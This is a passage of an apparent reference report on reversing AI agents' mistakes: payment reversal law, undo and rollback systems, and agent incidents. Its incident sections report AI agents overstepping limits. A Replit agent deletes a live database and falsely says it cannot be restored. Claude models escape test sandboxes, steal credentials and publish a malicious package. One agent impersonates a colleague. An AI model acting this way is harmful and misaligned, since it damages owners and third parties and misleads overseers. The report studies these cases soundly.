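| Card payment | The cardholder's bank, through a chargeback | Usually 120 days | Fraud, missing or faulty goods, billing errors | The merchant |
| ACH debit | The payer's bank, by returning the debit | Two banking days, or 60 days if a consumer didn't authorise it | Lack of funds, closed account, no authorisation | The company that collected the money, or its bank |
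| Wire transfer | The sender, until the bank accepts the order; after that, only if the bank agrees or the system's rules allow it | No fixed period | Any reason before acceptance; afterwards, lack of authorisation or certain mistakes | The sender, unless the payee returns the money |
| FedNow payment | The payee's bank, if it agrees to a request | Request within 60 days, or later for fraud | Any, but the bank may refuse | The payer or the payer's bank |
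| Cryptocurrency transfer | Only the recipient, by sending it back | None | None | The sender |

The first two are easier to reverse because the payee's side collects the money. To be allowed to collect, the payee agrees to rules that may require it to return the money, much as brokers accept an exchange's power to cancel their trades. In the other three, the payer sends the money, and the payee usually hasn't agreed to such rules.

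### Cancelling a wire or an instant payment

The rules for wires come from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted. New York's version, published in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), lets a sender cancel for any reason if the notice gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order. A bank usually accepts an order by carrying it out, so the sender may have very little time to cancel.

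Once the payee's bank has accepted, the sender can cancel the payment order only if that bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it. Even then, the order must have been unauthorised, or the sender must have made one of three mistakes: sending a duplicate, paying someone who wasn't entitled to the money, or paying too much. The second $5,000 payment qualifies as a duplicate. But the supplier's bank can take the money back from the supplier only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. The sender also normally has to cover a bank's losses and expenses from the attempt, including lawyers' fees, even if it fails.

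A company can give itself more time to cancel payments by dating its orders ahead. Under the Texas version of Article 4A, in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 4A.209* (1993), the sender's bank can't accept an order before the date set for carrying it out. If an agent dates each wire for the following day, the company has until then to find a duplicate and cancel it without anyone's agreement, but every correct payment also arrives a day later.

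FedNow leaves less room for this. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), a receiving bank that accepts a payment must make the money available to the payee immediately. To get the money back, the sending bank has to ask the receiving bank to return it. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) advise the receiving bank to answer by midnight on the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. The receiving bank can return all of the money, part of it or none. A return is a new payment in the opposite direction, so asking quickly does not guarantee that the sending bank will get the money back.

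Immediate payment has one exception. If the receiving bank has reasonable cause to believe that the payee isn't entitled to the money, it can hold the payment while it investigates, normally until midnight on the next business day. This allows a short time to recover the money, but only if the bank suspects something, and a second payment to a genuine supplier probably wouldn't look suspicious.

Consumers have some further protection. Under federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act overrides FedNow's rules where the two conflict. The act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, so a bank may have to refund a stolen payment that it can't recover. The act is less likely to help when an agent had permission to pay but paid the wrong person.

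### When a bank pays the victim

A refund doesn't always mean that anyone has recovered the money or undone the wider effects of the purchase. If a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $900 television online, a chargeback restores the cardholder's balance, but the thief still has the television and the shop usually bears the loss.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud who paid through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. In APP fraud, a fraudster deceives someone into sending money, such as a deposit to a builder who doesn't exist. Compensation was previously covered by a voluntary code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

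The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund, up to a total of £85,000 (Payment Expert, 2025). According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. Firms can deduct up to £100 unless the victim is vulnerable. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency.

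Victims have 13 months to claim. Firms then have five business days to pay, or up to 35 if they need to gather information. The PSR (2026) reports that firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. From 7 October 2024 to 31 March 2026, they reimbursed £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified.

The PSR's figures don't include the amount that firms recovered from the accounts that received the money. Suppose a victim loses £1,000, the sending firm deducts £100 from the refund, and the two firms pay £450 each. The victim gets back 90% of the loss, but if the fraudster has already moved the £1,000 elsewhere, the victim and the firms together have recovered nothing. In the cost model at the start of this reference, *s*, the share of harm that recovery removes, would be 0.9 for the victim and zero for the group. An agent's owner who can count on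 a refund may therefore underestimate what the agent's mistakes cost everyone else.

Making firms pay seems to have prevented some fraud. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, estimated in an independent review that losses had fallen by £73 million a year. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the firms that previously had the most fraud improved the most. The estimate depends on what losses would have been without the scheme, which nobody can observe. But a reduction is plausible, since a receiving firm that must pay half of each refund has a stronger reason to look for fraudsters among its customers.

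The review also found that firms now reimburse 65% of APP losses overall, up from 54%. That is well below the 88% because it includes fraud that the scheme doesn't cover, such as many international payments. (The review's figure for qualifying claims is 97%. The PSR's is lower perhaps partly because it counts the £100 deduction and anything above the cap as money not reimbursed.)

Most mistakes by AI agents would fall outside the scheme. The PSR defines an APP scam as one in which a consumer is deceived into paying, so an agent's accidental payment to the wrong supplier doesn't qualify. If a fraudster deceives the agent and the consumer never sees the message, it is unclear whether the consumer has been deceived.

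### Citibank's $894 million mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank accidentally paid off a loan owed by the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank administered the loan, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It meant to send them $7.8 million in interest that day, but it also sent the entire outstanding principal, $894 million, from its own funds. The ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes what went wrong.

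In Citibank's software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the loan as if Revlon were repaying it in full and direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. According to the manual, this required changing three settings, but the employee who entered the payment changed only one.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure then required two other people to approve the payment. Both believed, as the first employee did, that one setting was enough. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only one error in a hundred gets past both. Here the second reviewer added almost nothing, because both reviewers shared the misunderstanding that had caused the error.

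The emails asking for their approval described what the payment was meant to do, which made matters worse. The final approver replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account. The software then showed a warning that money would leave the bank, without the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the employee at the screen clicked "yes". An automatic check beforehand that compared the outgoing total with the $7.8 million due in interest would have stopped the payment, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

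Finding the mistake was much easier than preventing it, which supports Patil and colleagues' view that people judge results better than plans. At about nine the next morning, one of the people who had approved the payment began a routine comparison of money in and money out, and within 40 minutes he reported that the principal seemed to have gone. Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon, less than a day after sending it.

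Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, because Citibank had repaid them in full, three years early, when Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

New York law generally requires people to return money they receive by mistake, but it makes an exception for creditors who receive what a borrower owes them. Choate (2022) recounts that a trial court applied the exception in February 2021 and let the managers keep the money. The appeals court overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022, holding that the exception didn't apply because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due.

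Citibank noticed its error in about 15 hours but had to wait more than two years for a favourable ruling. It could still recover the money partly because the trial court had quickly barred the managers from moving it. A company whose agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account is unlikely to get a freezing order in time, and the legal costs could easily exceed the payment.

### What a right to reverse costs

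The exception for creditors exists because recipients also need to know when money is theirs. The Second Circuit discusses a 1991 New York case, *Banque Worms*, in which a company told its bank to repay a loan of nearly $2 million and then changed its mind. The bank sent the money anyway, then asked for it back. The lender refused, and New York's highest court let it keep the money because the debt was already due.

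That rule protects a lender that has received what it was owed, at the expense of a bank that failed to carry out a cancellation in time. Under card rules, by contrast, a shop may have to return a payment four months after sending the goods, so it has to allow for that in its prices or keep money in reserve. If owners could easily reverse their agents' purchases, sellers might wait longer before shipping, or ask for a payment they can rely on.

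A right to a refund can also invite false claims. A customer may receive the goods and then say that someone else used the card. In the UK, some firms feared that compulsory reimbursement would bring a flood of claims, or make people less careful because they would have little to lose.

Neither fear has clearly come true. Claims rose over the first 13 months and have been steady since. Firms have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, and the PSR sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. The review also found no evidence of significant moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for them.

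The 3% is weak evidence, however. Firms can reject a claim only if the customer was particularly careless, so people could become somewhat less careful without changing the figure. It also doesn't measure dishonesty. Of about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, about 301,500 qualified for reimbursement. The other 31% include disputes such as those over poor work by a real builder. Most of these claims may be honest, but firms still have to investigate them, as they would under any system that corrects mistakes on request.

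Payment rules are meant to discourage weak claims by making them cost money. The UK uses the £100 deduction, and the wire rules charge senders for attempts to cancel. Both also discourage some valid claims. If an agent makes a hundred mistaken payments of £60 each and its owner claims for each one separately, the deduction could wipe out every refund.

### Payment schemes for AI agents

Companies that want agents to shop have had to decide how much people approve beforehand and what they can dispute later. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025. Google said more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

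AP2 uses "mandates", digital permissions whose signatures make later tampering detectable. In the current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user sees the exact purchase and approves it if they are present. Otherwise, they approve limits in advance, such as a budget, and the agent signs for the purchase. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment details then check the purchase against those limits.

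Because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, these checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, and the screen where the user gives consent can't depend on a language model. The specification also advises making each advance permission expire as soon as the task allows.

| Stage | What AP2 provides |
|---|---|
| Prior consent | Approval of the exact purchase, or of limits on what the agent may buy |
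| Check before payment | Automatic comparison of the purchase with the user's permission |
| Later dispute | Signed permissions and receipts as evidence, with the decision left to others |

An agent also mustn't use the same permission again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. Without that rule, an agent with a $1,000 budget could make several $1,000 purchases. But the specification relies on the agent to follow the rule, even though it otherwise treats the agent as untrusted. Someone else would have to watch for repeated use to make the limit dependable.

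Some requests are also hard to turn into limits. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, for at most $1,000. Software can check the price, but whether the agent found the best seats is a matter of judgement. The merchant can call the user back to choose between the options, or sell the cheapest tickets that fit the request. A user who gets poor seats for $990 would have little in the signed record to support a complaint.

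In a dispute, the record can help either side. If an agent buys blue shoes when the user asked for red, and the user never saw the order, the user can cite the signed limits to show that the agent exceeded them. If the user approved the final order for blue shoes, the same kind of record supports the merchant. PayPal promotes such records as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants, and they should make false claims harder.

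But approving a purchase can also make it harder for the shopper to correct, because the signature proves that they approved the order, whether or not they read it. A shopper who clicks "confirm" as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands may miss a wrong colour or delivery address.

AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss. The first version lists evidence for common disputes but leaves each payment network to assign liability, and the current version excludes dispute resolution from its scope. The existing chargeback system would still apply to card purchases.

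Visa and Mastercard announced schemes of their own in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can link to a particular agent. Visa's also lets cardholders set spending limits. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe followed in September 2025 with the Agentic Commerce Protocol. It limits each payment token to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its payment company. All these schemes limit the possible damage beforehand and rely on older card rules to correct mistakes afterwards.

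That reliance may become a weakness. The first version of AP2 supported only payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments, with instant bank transfers planned for later. Merchants would have good reason to prefer transfers, which arrive at once and are hard to reverse. A buyer who paid by transfer could hold signed proof that an agent broke its limits and still have no way to make the seller's bank return the money.

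## Whether undoing an action restores what was there

Reversing a payment is hard mainly because someone else has the money. Undo often works better when an agent changes only its owner's files and databases, because nobody outside has to agree to the repair. But undo methods differ in what they leave behind, and in recent experiments, undo commands restored only part of the earlier state or destroyed good work in some everyday cases.

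### Snapshots and transactions

A snapshot is a copy of the current state that software saves before an agent acts and restores if the action is wrong. Making a full copy before every action would be slow, but software can save only what has changed since the last snapshot. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for running programs as well as files. Running programs need to be saved too because they keep data in memory. If an agent changes a server's settings file and the server loads it, restoring the file doesn't change the settings already in use.

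Rolling back a database transaction restores the earlier data exactly, but it works only before the commit, and an agent's tool may commit immediately. Waghmare and Sufi tested a published tool for SQLite, a common database program, and found that it committed each update before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to roll back. Undoing the update required saving the old value beforehand and writing it back.

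### A booking that fails at the third step

A transaction also needs one system that controls all the data, but an agent booking a trip deals with several companies. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long tasks in 1987. A saga divides a task into steps that each take effect separately, and pairs every step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. Zhai and colleagues modelled their classes of reversible, compensable and irreversible actions on this pattern.

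Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a conference.

| Step | Result | Compensating action | Lost after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book flight, £240 | Succeeds | Cancel for a £40 fee | £40 |
| 2. Book hotel, £180 | Succeeds | Cancel free of charge before 6 p.m. | £0 |
| 3. Buy conference ticket, £300, non-refundable | Fails, sold out | None needed | £0 |

The software records each booking reference as it goes. When the third step fails, it cancels the hotel and gets £180 back, then cancels the flight and gets £200 back. The saga has compensated for the bookings without restoring what was there, because the traveller has lost £40. Others may have lost out too, such as a customer who found the flight full while the agent held the last seat.

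The order of the steps affects the cost. If the agent tries to buy the ticket first, a sell-out costs nothing. But if it gets the ticket and then finds the flight full, the traveller is stuck with a £300 ticket. Say the ticket is unavailable one time in five and the flight one time in twenty, independently of each other, and the hotel always has room. Then the average loss is

flight first: 0.95 × 0.2 × £40 = £7.60

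ticket first: 0.8 × 0.05 × £300 = £12.

An agent that has to make three purchases, one of them non-refundable, should leave that one until last, even though it is the step most likely to fail. The agent could also check that all three are available before buying anything, although someone else may take the last ticket before it pays.

A compensating action, such as cancelling a hotel booking, can also fail. If the hotel's website is down, the software has to keep trying, and it may not succeed before free cancellation ends at 6 p.m.

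The software also has to undo steps in reverse order. If an agent creates a folder and then a file inside it, the file has to be deleted first. The procedure published by Zhai and colleagues starts with the earliest action, so it would try to delete the folder while the file was still in it.

One procedure is for users who change their minds partway through a task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, keeps everything before that, and undoes the rest. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel, and the traveller decides to stay with a friend, the agent cancels the hotel and keeps the flight. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as when the agent started from scratch, and the agent threw away roughly a fifteenth as much completed work. But the procedure can undo too much. If the agent had booked the hotel first, the procedure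 would cancel both, and the traveller would pay £40 to cancel a flight they still needed.

### Holding an action until software has checked it

Compensation is of little use when an email containing private information goes to the wrong person. Another method is to delay sending emails. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the agent works on a shadow copy of its files, where it sees its own changes while the real files stay as they were. Emails and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Software then checks the files and messages together, and either applies the changes to the real files and sends the messages or discards everything.

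Checking an agent's steps together can expose dangers that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues on Slack. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can stop the message.

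Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks with dangers of this sort. An agent without safeguards took the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing safeguards prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all of them. But the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon handles, so its advantage in ordinary work is probably smaller.

Discarding the shadow copy also worked better than the usual Git commands. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon left nothing behind, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore command typically left 73 differences because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. The task could not continue in any of those trials. A more thorough pair of Git commands removed the leftover files but still failed in three trials because it didn't restore a file's permissions.

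Delayed release is an automatic pre-check. While the email is in the outbox, there is nothing to undo. Once Cordon sends it, the system can only keep a record to help with compensation. The delay also limits what an agent can do in one go. For example, an agent that has to ask a supplier for a price before placing an order can't finish while its question is in the outbox.

### When someone else has changed the data since

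Undo is riskier if other people have kept working after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi reported experiments on this in November 2026. In the first, an agent edited a text file, and then there was either no other edit, an edit to a different paragraph, or an edit to the same line. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Each result in the table held for all four versions of the test file.

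| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Different paragraph | Later edit erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Same line | Later edit erased | File left alone | File left alone |

Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any. The three-way merge avoids this by comparing the original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. If an agent has rewritten the delivery terms in a price list and a colleague has since corrected a phone number, the merge restores the old terms and keeps the new number. When both have changed the same line, the software leaves the choice of wording to a person.

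A merge can also finish without conflicts and still give the wrong result. If an agent changed a price and a colleague then updated a total in another paragraph to match, undoing the agent's edit with a merge restores the old price but keeps the new total, which no longer matches.

In the Git experiments, the documented command for undoing a commit, which is a saved set of changes, did not always restore the earlier state. It worked when no other operation was in progress. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was pending. A developer who then committed again would create an ordinary commit with no link to the second line of work. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings had classed a Git commit as fully restorable.

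The same command also removes the latest commit, whoever made it. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. Software that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest did not run the command, so the colleague's commit stayed on the branch.

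In the database experiment, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compares the two states would count this as a perfect recovery, even though someone had lost their work. A proper test also has to check that legitimate later changes survive.

A conditional update is safer for single values. It restores the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. In the tests, it restored the old value when people had edited other rows, and did nothing when someone had since edited the same row.

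Even closing a browser tab gave mixed results. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and none of them recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting. (The tests controlled Safari in a different way, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.)

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular weaknesses. The Git and database results each come from two small examples, and the later changes always happened one at a time, never during the undo. The experiments therefore can't show how often undo fails in practice.

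### When several agents share the work

When several agents are running, another agent is nearly always working on the same data. Suppose one agent enters a wrong exchange rate, a second uses it to prepare 40 quotes, and a third files them. Restoring the rate leaves the 40 quotes wrong. Restoring all the data to the moment before the mistake removes the wrong quotes, but also erases any correct work other agents did since. To undo only the affected work, the software needs a record of which results each action relied on. Cordon keeps such a record, but only within a single task.

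Planarian can give each attempt its own isolated copy of the agent's files and programs, so one attempt can't spoil another. But if an owner used such copies to keep agents apart, someone would eventually have to combine their work, and overlapping edits would cause the same trouble as in the merge experiment.

Software could also flag such conflicts as they arise. Yang, Pu and colleagues (*Task-State Governance*, 2026) built TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. If a coworker changes a shared document while the agent is working on it, TaskVM shows the user both values and lets them choose which to keep.

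Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also make it repeat an action it has already completed. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, and the software restores it to just before the payment. The money has gone, but as far as the agent can tell, it hasn't paid yet. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* why the usual protection may not work. Ordinary programs attach a unique reference to each payment request so that the payment service can ignore a repeat. A restored agent writes its request again and may use a new reference, in which case the service treats it as a new payment. In a small experiment for *ACRFence* (2026), agents repeated a completed action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

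A record of completed outward actions, such as payments, can prevent a restored agent from repeating them if the record survives the restore. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) mentions a system called Crab that works this way. When a restored agent tries to repeat a completed action, Crab returns a stored response instead of carrying out the action again. An owner should therefore keep the list of payments out of the snapshot. Otherwise, the restore erases the record of any payments made since the snapshot, and the agent may make them again.

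### How well recovery systems work

Until recently, few researchers had studied recovery for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 had any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues describe their counts as rough estimates, but they made a special effort to find work on rollback, so they probably haven't understated its share by much.

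*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves an AI agent's files and conversation history each time the agent makes a decision. When the agent thinks it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note on what went wrong. The software then restores the files and history from that point and adds the note.

The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a list of requirements that the agent couldn't see. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program returned the first requirement the work had failed. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The figures in the table are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

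| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation history | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An agent that got its old history back but not its old files did much worse than one that never rewound, probably because the restored history no longer matched the files. This suggests that a partial restoration can be worse than none, at least when the agent has to keep working afterwards.

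One task, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows why restoration can matter more than compensation. The agent had to leave six deliberately damaged image files unchanged because the software needed them for its tests. It ran a program with the wrong setting and replaced them with valid images. An agent without rewind made six new damaged files. The software correctly rejected these, but they weren't the originals, so the task failed. An agent that started over after each failure recovered the originals but lost its other repairs each time, and failed after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

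The tasks suited rewinding because many involved commands that destroy data, and the program alerted the agent that something was wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When the researchers restarted 50 failed runs from the point where they got stuck, AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that simply carried on.

Zhuang and colleagues also had a second model review each action for safety beforehand. GPT-5.4 completed considerably fewer tasks with this check than with no safeguard. This is only weak evidence against automatic checks, because this check looked for unsafe actions and most failures were engineering mistakes.

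AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. Planarian also covers outside services if they offer a way to reverse changes. For each change to a supported service, Planarian records an action that would undo it. For a database, it saves the old values in the same transaction that changes them, so the agent can't change a row without leaving a copy. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up a database and writes a report on what it changed. If software restores only the report, the report no longer matches the database.

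Planarian made system and database administration tasks take between 1% and 3% longer. Patil and colleagues had worried about the overhead of keeping earlier versions when they designed GoEx, and this result suggests that the added time, at least, can be small. An agent playing a Mario game also scored 15 times as high with Planarian as without it. But the ability to retry any jump from just before it is an obvious advantage in such a game, and most work isn't like that.

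Restoring the agent itself often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. They judged that returning the agents to the moment before the first mistake would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would simply have followed again. (A language model made these judgements, so the numbers are approximate.)

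In another reported case, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for an answer until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would have kept the wrong name.

### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software, deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin. According to Lemkin, the agent told him that restoring the data was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it worked.

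If an agent wrongly says that lost data cannot be recovered, a user who believes it may miss the recovery window. The system that stores the data is a better source than the agent because it has a record of which copies exist. TaskVM takes a similar approach by labelling each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it can restore and which effects will remain. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface. The replays for both interfaces had the same outcomes, so the study measured how in control people felt, not whether they recovered more.

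In April 2026, an agent used by PocketOS, a software company and Railway customer, deleted a live database with a single call. The backups were on the same storage volume, so PocketOS lost access to them too.

News reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. According to Railway, the agent's call hadn't destroyed the data, but PocketOS could only wait for Railway to recover it. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy with another provider, under a password the agent didn't have, it could have restored most of its data itself, though it would still have lost any changes made since that copy.

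## Which actions of AI agents cannot be reversed

Whether an action is irreversible often depends on who tries to undo it. PocketOS could not restore its database without help, but Railway could. The table groups irreversible actions by what prevents the repair, and the groups overlap. For example, an email that leaks a customer list both discloses information and gives other people something to copy.

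| Action | Why the earlier state can't return | What someone can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing information | People remember it and may have copied it | Replace the secret if it is a password, and warn those affected |
| Destroying the only copy | Nothing remains to copy back | Rebuild the data from other sources |
| Making a final transfer | Only the recipient can send it back | Ask, sue or claim on insurance |
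| Causing physical change or injury | Many changes to materials and bodies go only one way | Limit the harm, treat, replace or pay |
| Making a statement on which others act | People have made choices they can't take back | Correct it, honour it or pay for the loss |
| Releasing something that others copy or run | The copies are outside the owner's control | Withdraw the original and warn people who have copies |
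| Removing the means of correction | The next mistake has no remedy | Recreate the backup or access before anyone needs it |

### Leaked and destroyed data

People who have read a leaked message still know what it said after it is deleted. But sometimes the owner can make the leaked information useless. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a security test that should have had no internet access. The model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The company can replace the credentials so that the stolen ones stop working. If the rows contained customers' addresses or medical details, it has no similar way to protect those customers.

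Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a theft even when nobody notices it, because the thief has to use them at once. A thief can keep a long-lived credential and use it much later. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials to people who publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

Destroyed data can be recovered only if a copy survives, and the owner may not know whether one does. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the live systems of an online course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The database had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. According to Grigorev's account, alexeyondata's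 *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the automated snapshots disappeared as well.

Grigorev had no way to restore the data himself. He upgraded to a support plan that costs him an extra 10%, and AWS recovered the database in about 24 hours. If AWS had kept no copy, the deletion would have been irreversible. Before giving an agent permission to delete data, an owner should find out what copies the hosting company keeps and for how long.

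### Transfers, physical changes and promises

An irreversible transfer differs from destruction because the thing transferred still exists. In February 2026, a user of the social network X asked the AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency. The bot instead sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, worth roughly $442,000 at the market price, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Observers suspected a misplaced decimal point or a fault in the interface. According to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, these were all the LOBSTAR tokens the bot held.

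The tokens are interchangeable, so the recipient could have put everything right by sending back the same number. Instead, the recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. The token's price later rose by about 32%, so replacing those tokens would have become more expensive. (The $442,000 probably overstates the loss. The bot had sent about 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, and selling that many at once would have pushed the price down.)

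Physical actions are still a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's February 2026 study included a group of tool calls that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Claude rated their average risk at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, one of the highest scores among the published examples, though some of the calls may have been simulated. If an agent puts a container on the wrong shelf, someone can move it back, but sodium reacts violently with water, so the recovery window may last only seconds if the shelf is wet. After that, staff can put out the fire and treat the injured, but they can't restore the laboratory or the injured people from a saved copy. Such actions may become more common, since Anthropic has begun a research preview of a specification for agents that operate physical devices.

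Statements become harder to correct as people act on them. Suppose an agent tells the wrong finalist that she has got a job. If the company writes again within the hour, an apology may be enough. If she has already resigned from her old job, a correction won't get that job back. The company can still compensate her for the loss or make the statement true by hiring her. Leaks and deletions can't be remedied by making a statement true, and even for statements this works only on a small scale, because the company can't hire 50 applicants if the agent has promised them all the same job.

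### A package that ran on 15 systems

A harmful release can have effects that remain after it is withdrawn, as another incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows. During a misconfigured security test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, and by then it had run on 15 real systems.

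One of the 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. Removing the package from PyPI prevented further downloads, but it did not reverse anything on the 15 systems or cancel the stolen credentials. Each owner had to learn what had happened before doing either, and Anthropic found the incident only later, in a review of old test records.

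The model had been told that it had no internet access. It recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In a simulation, the same action would have had no outside effects to reverse. Whoever classifies an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed therefore needs more reliable information about where the agent is running than the agent's own belief.

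Fifteen systems is a small number, probably more because few people already used the package than because the exposure was short. PyPI describes an attack in which people put malware into new versions of LiteLLM, a popular package. These versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times, or about 47,000 times per hour. (The number of affected systems may be lower, since one system can download a package repeatedly.) The damage from a release depends heavily on how many people already trust and install the package, so an agent that can update a popular package needs tighter limits than one that can only publish a new one.

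People who install packages can leave time for bad releases to be caught first. PyPI suggests setting installation software to ignore anything released in the past few days. A three-day delay would have protected users from both of these releases, since each was gone within three hours. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them, and someone still has to examine new packages early, as the security company's scanner was doing.

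Some releases don't damage the systems that receive them but are just as hard to recall. In March 2026, a routine update accidentally included the full source code of Claude Code. Within hours, developers had copied roughly 512,000 lines of it, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026). No agent was responsible, but an agent with permission to publish updates could make the same mistake. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have more lasting effects. The developer could delete its own public copy but couldn't update or switch off copies that other people were running.

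### When reversible actions stop being reversible

Deleting a backup usually does no harm if a new one finishes that night and nothing goes wrong before then. Until it finishes, though, deleting the original data would destroy the only copy. An agent that removes the last administrator's access makes an otherwise easy repair require outside help. Logs are different because nobody can recreate them afterwards. If an agent deletes the list of records it has changed, the old values may survive in a backup, but the owner no longer knows which ones to restore.

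How serious such an action is therefore depends on what the backup, log or account was protecting. Losing the backup of a lunch menu does little harm, but a hospital's backup deserves nearly as much protection as the patient records.

An action can also become irreversible with time, as a Salesforce deletion does after 15 days. In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the record for a tool can include an undo window, and a company that treats an action as restorable because it saves a copy has to state how long it keeps the copy. Software that uses these classes would have to change an action's class when the window closes.

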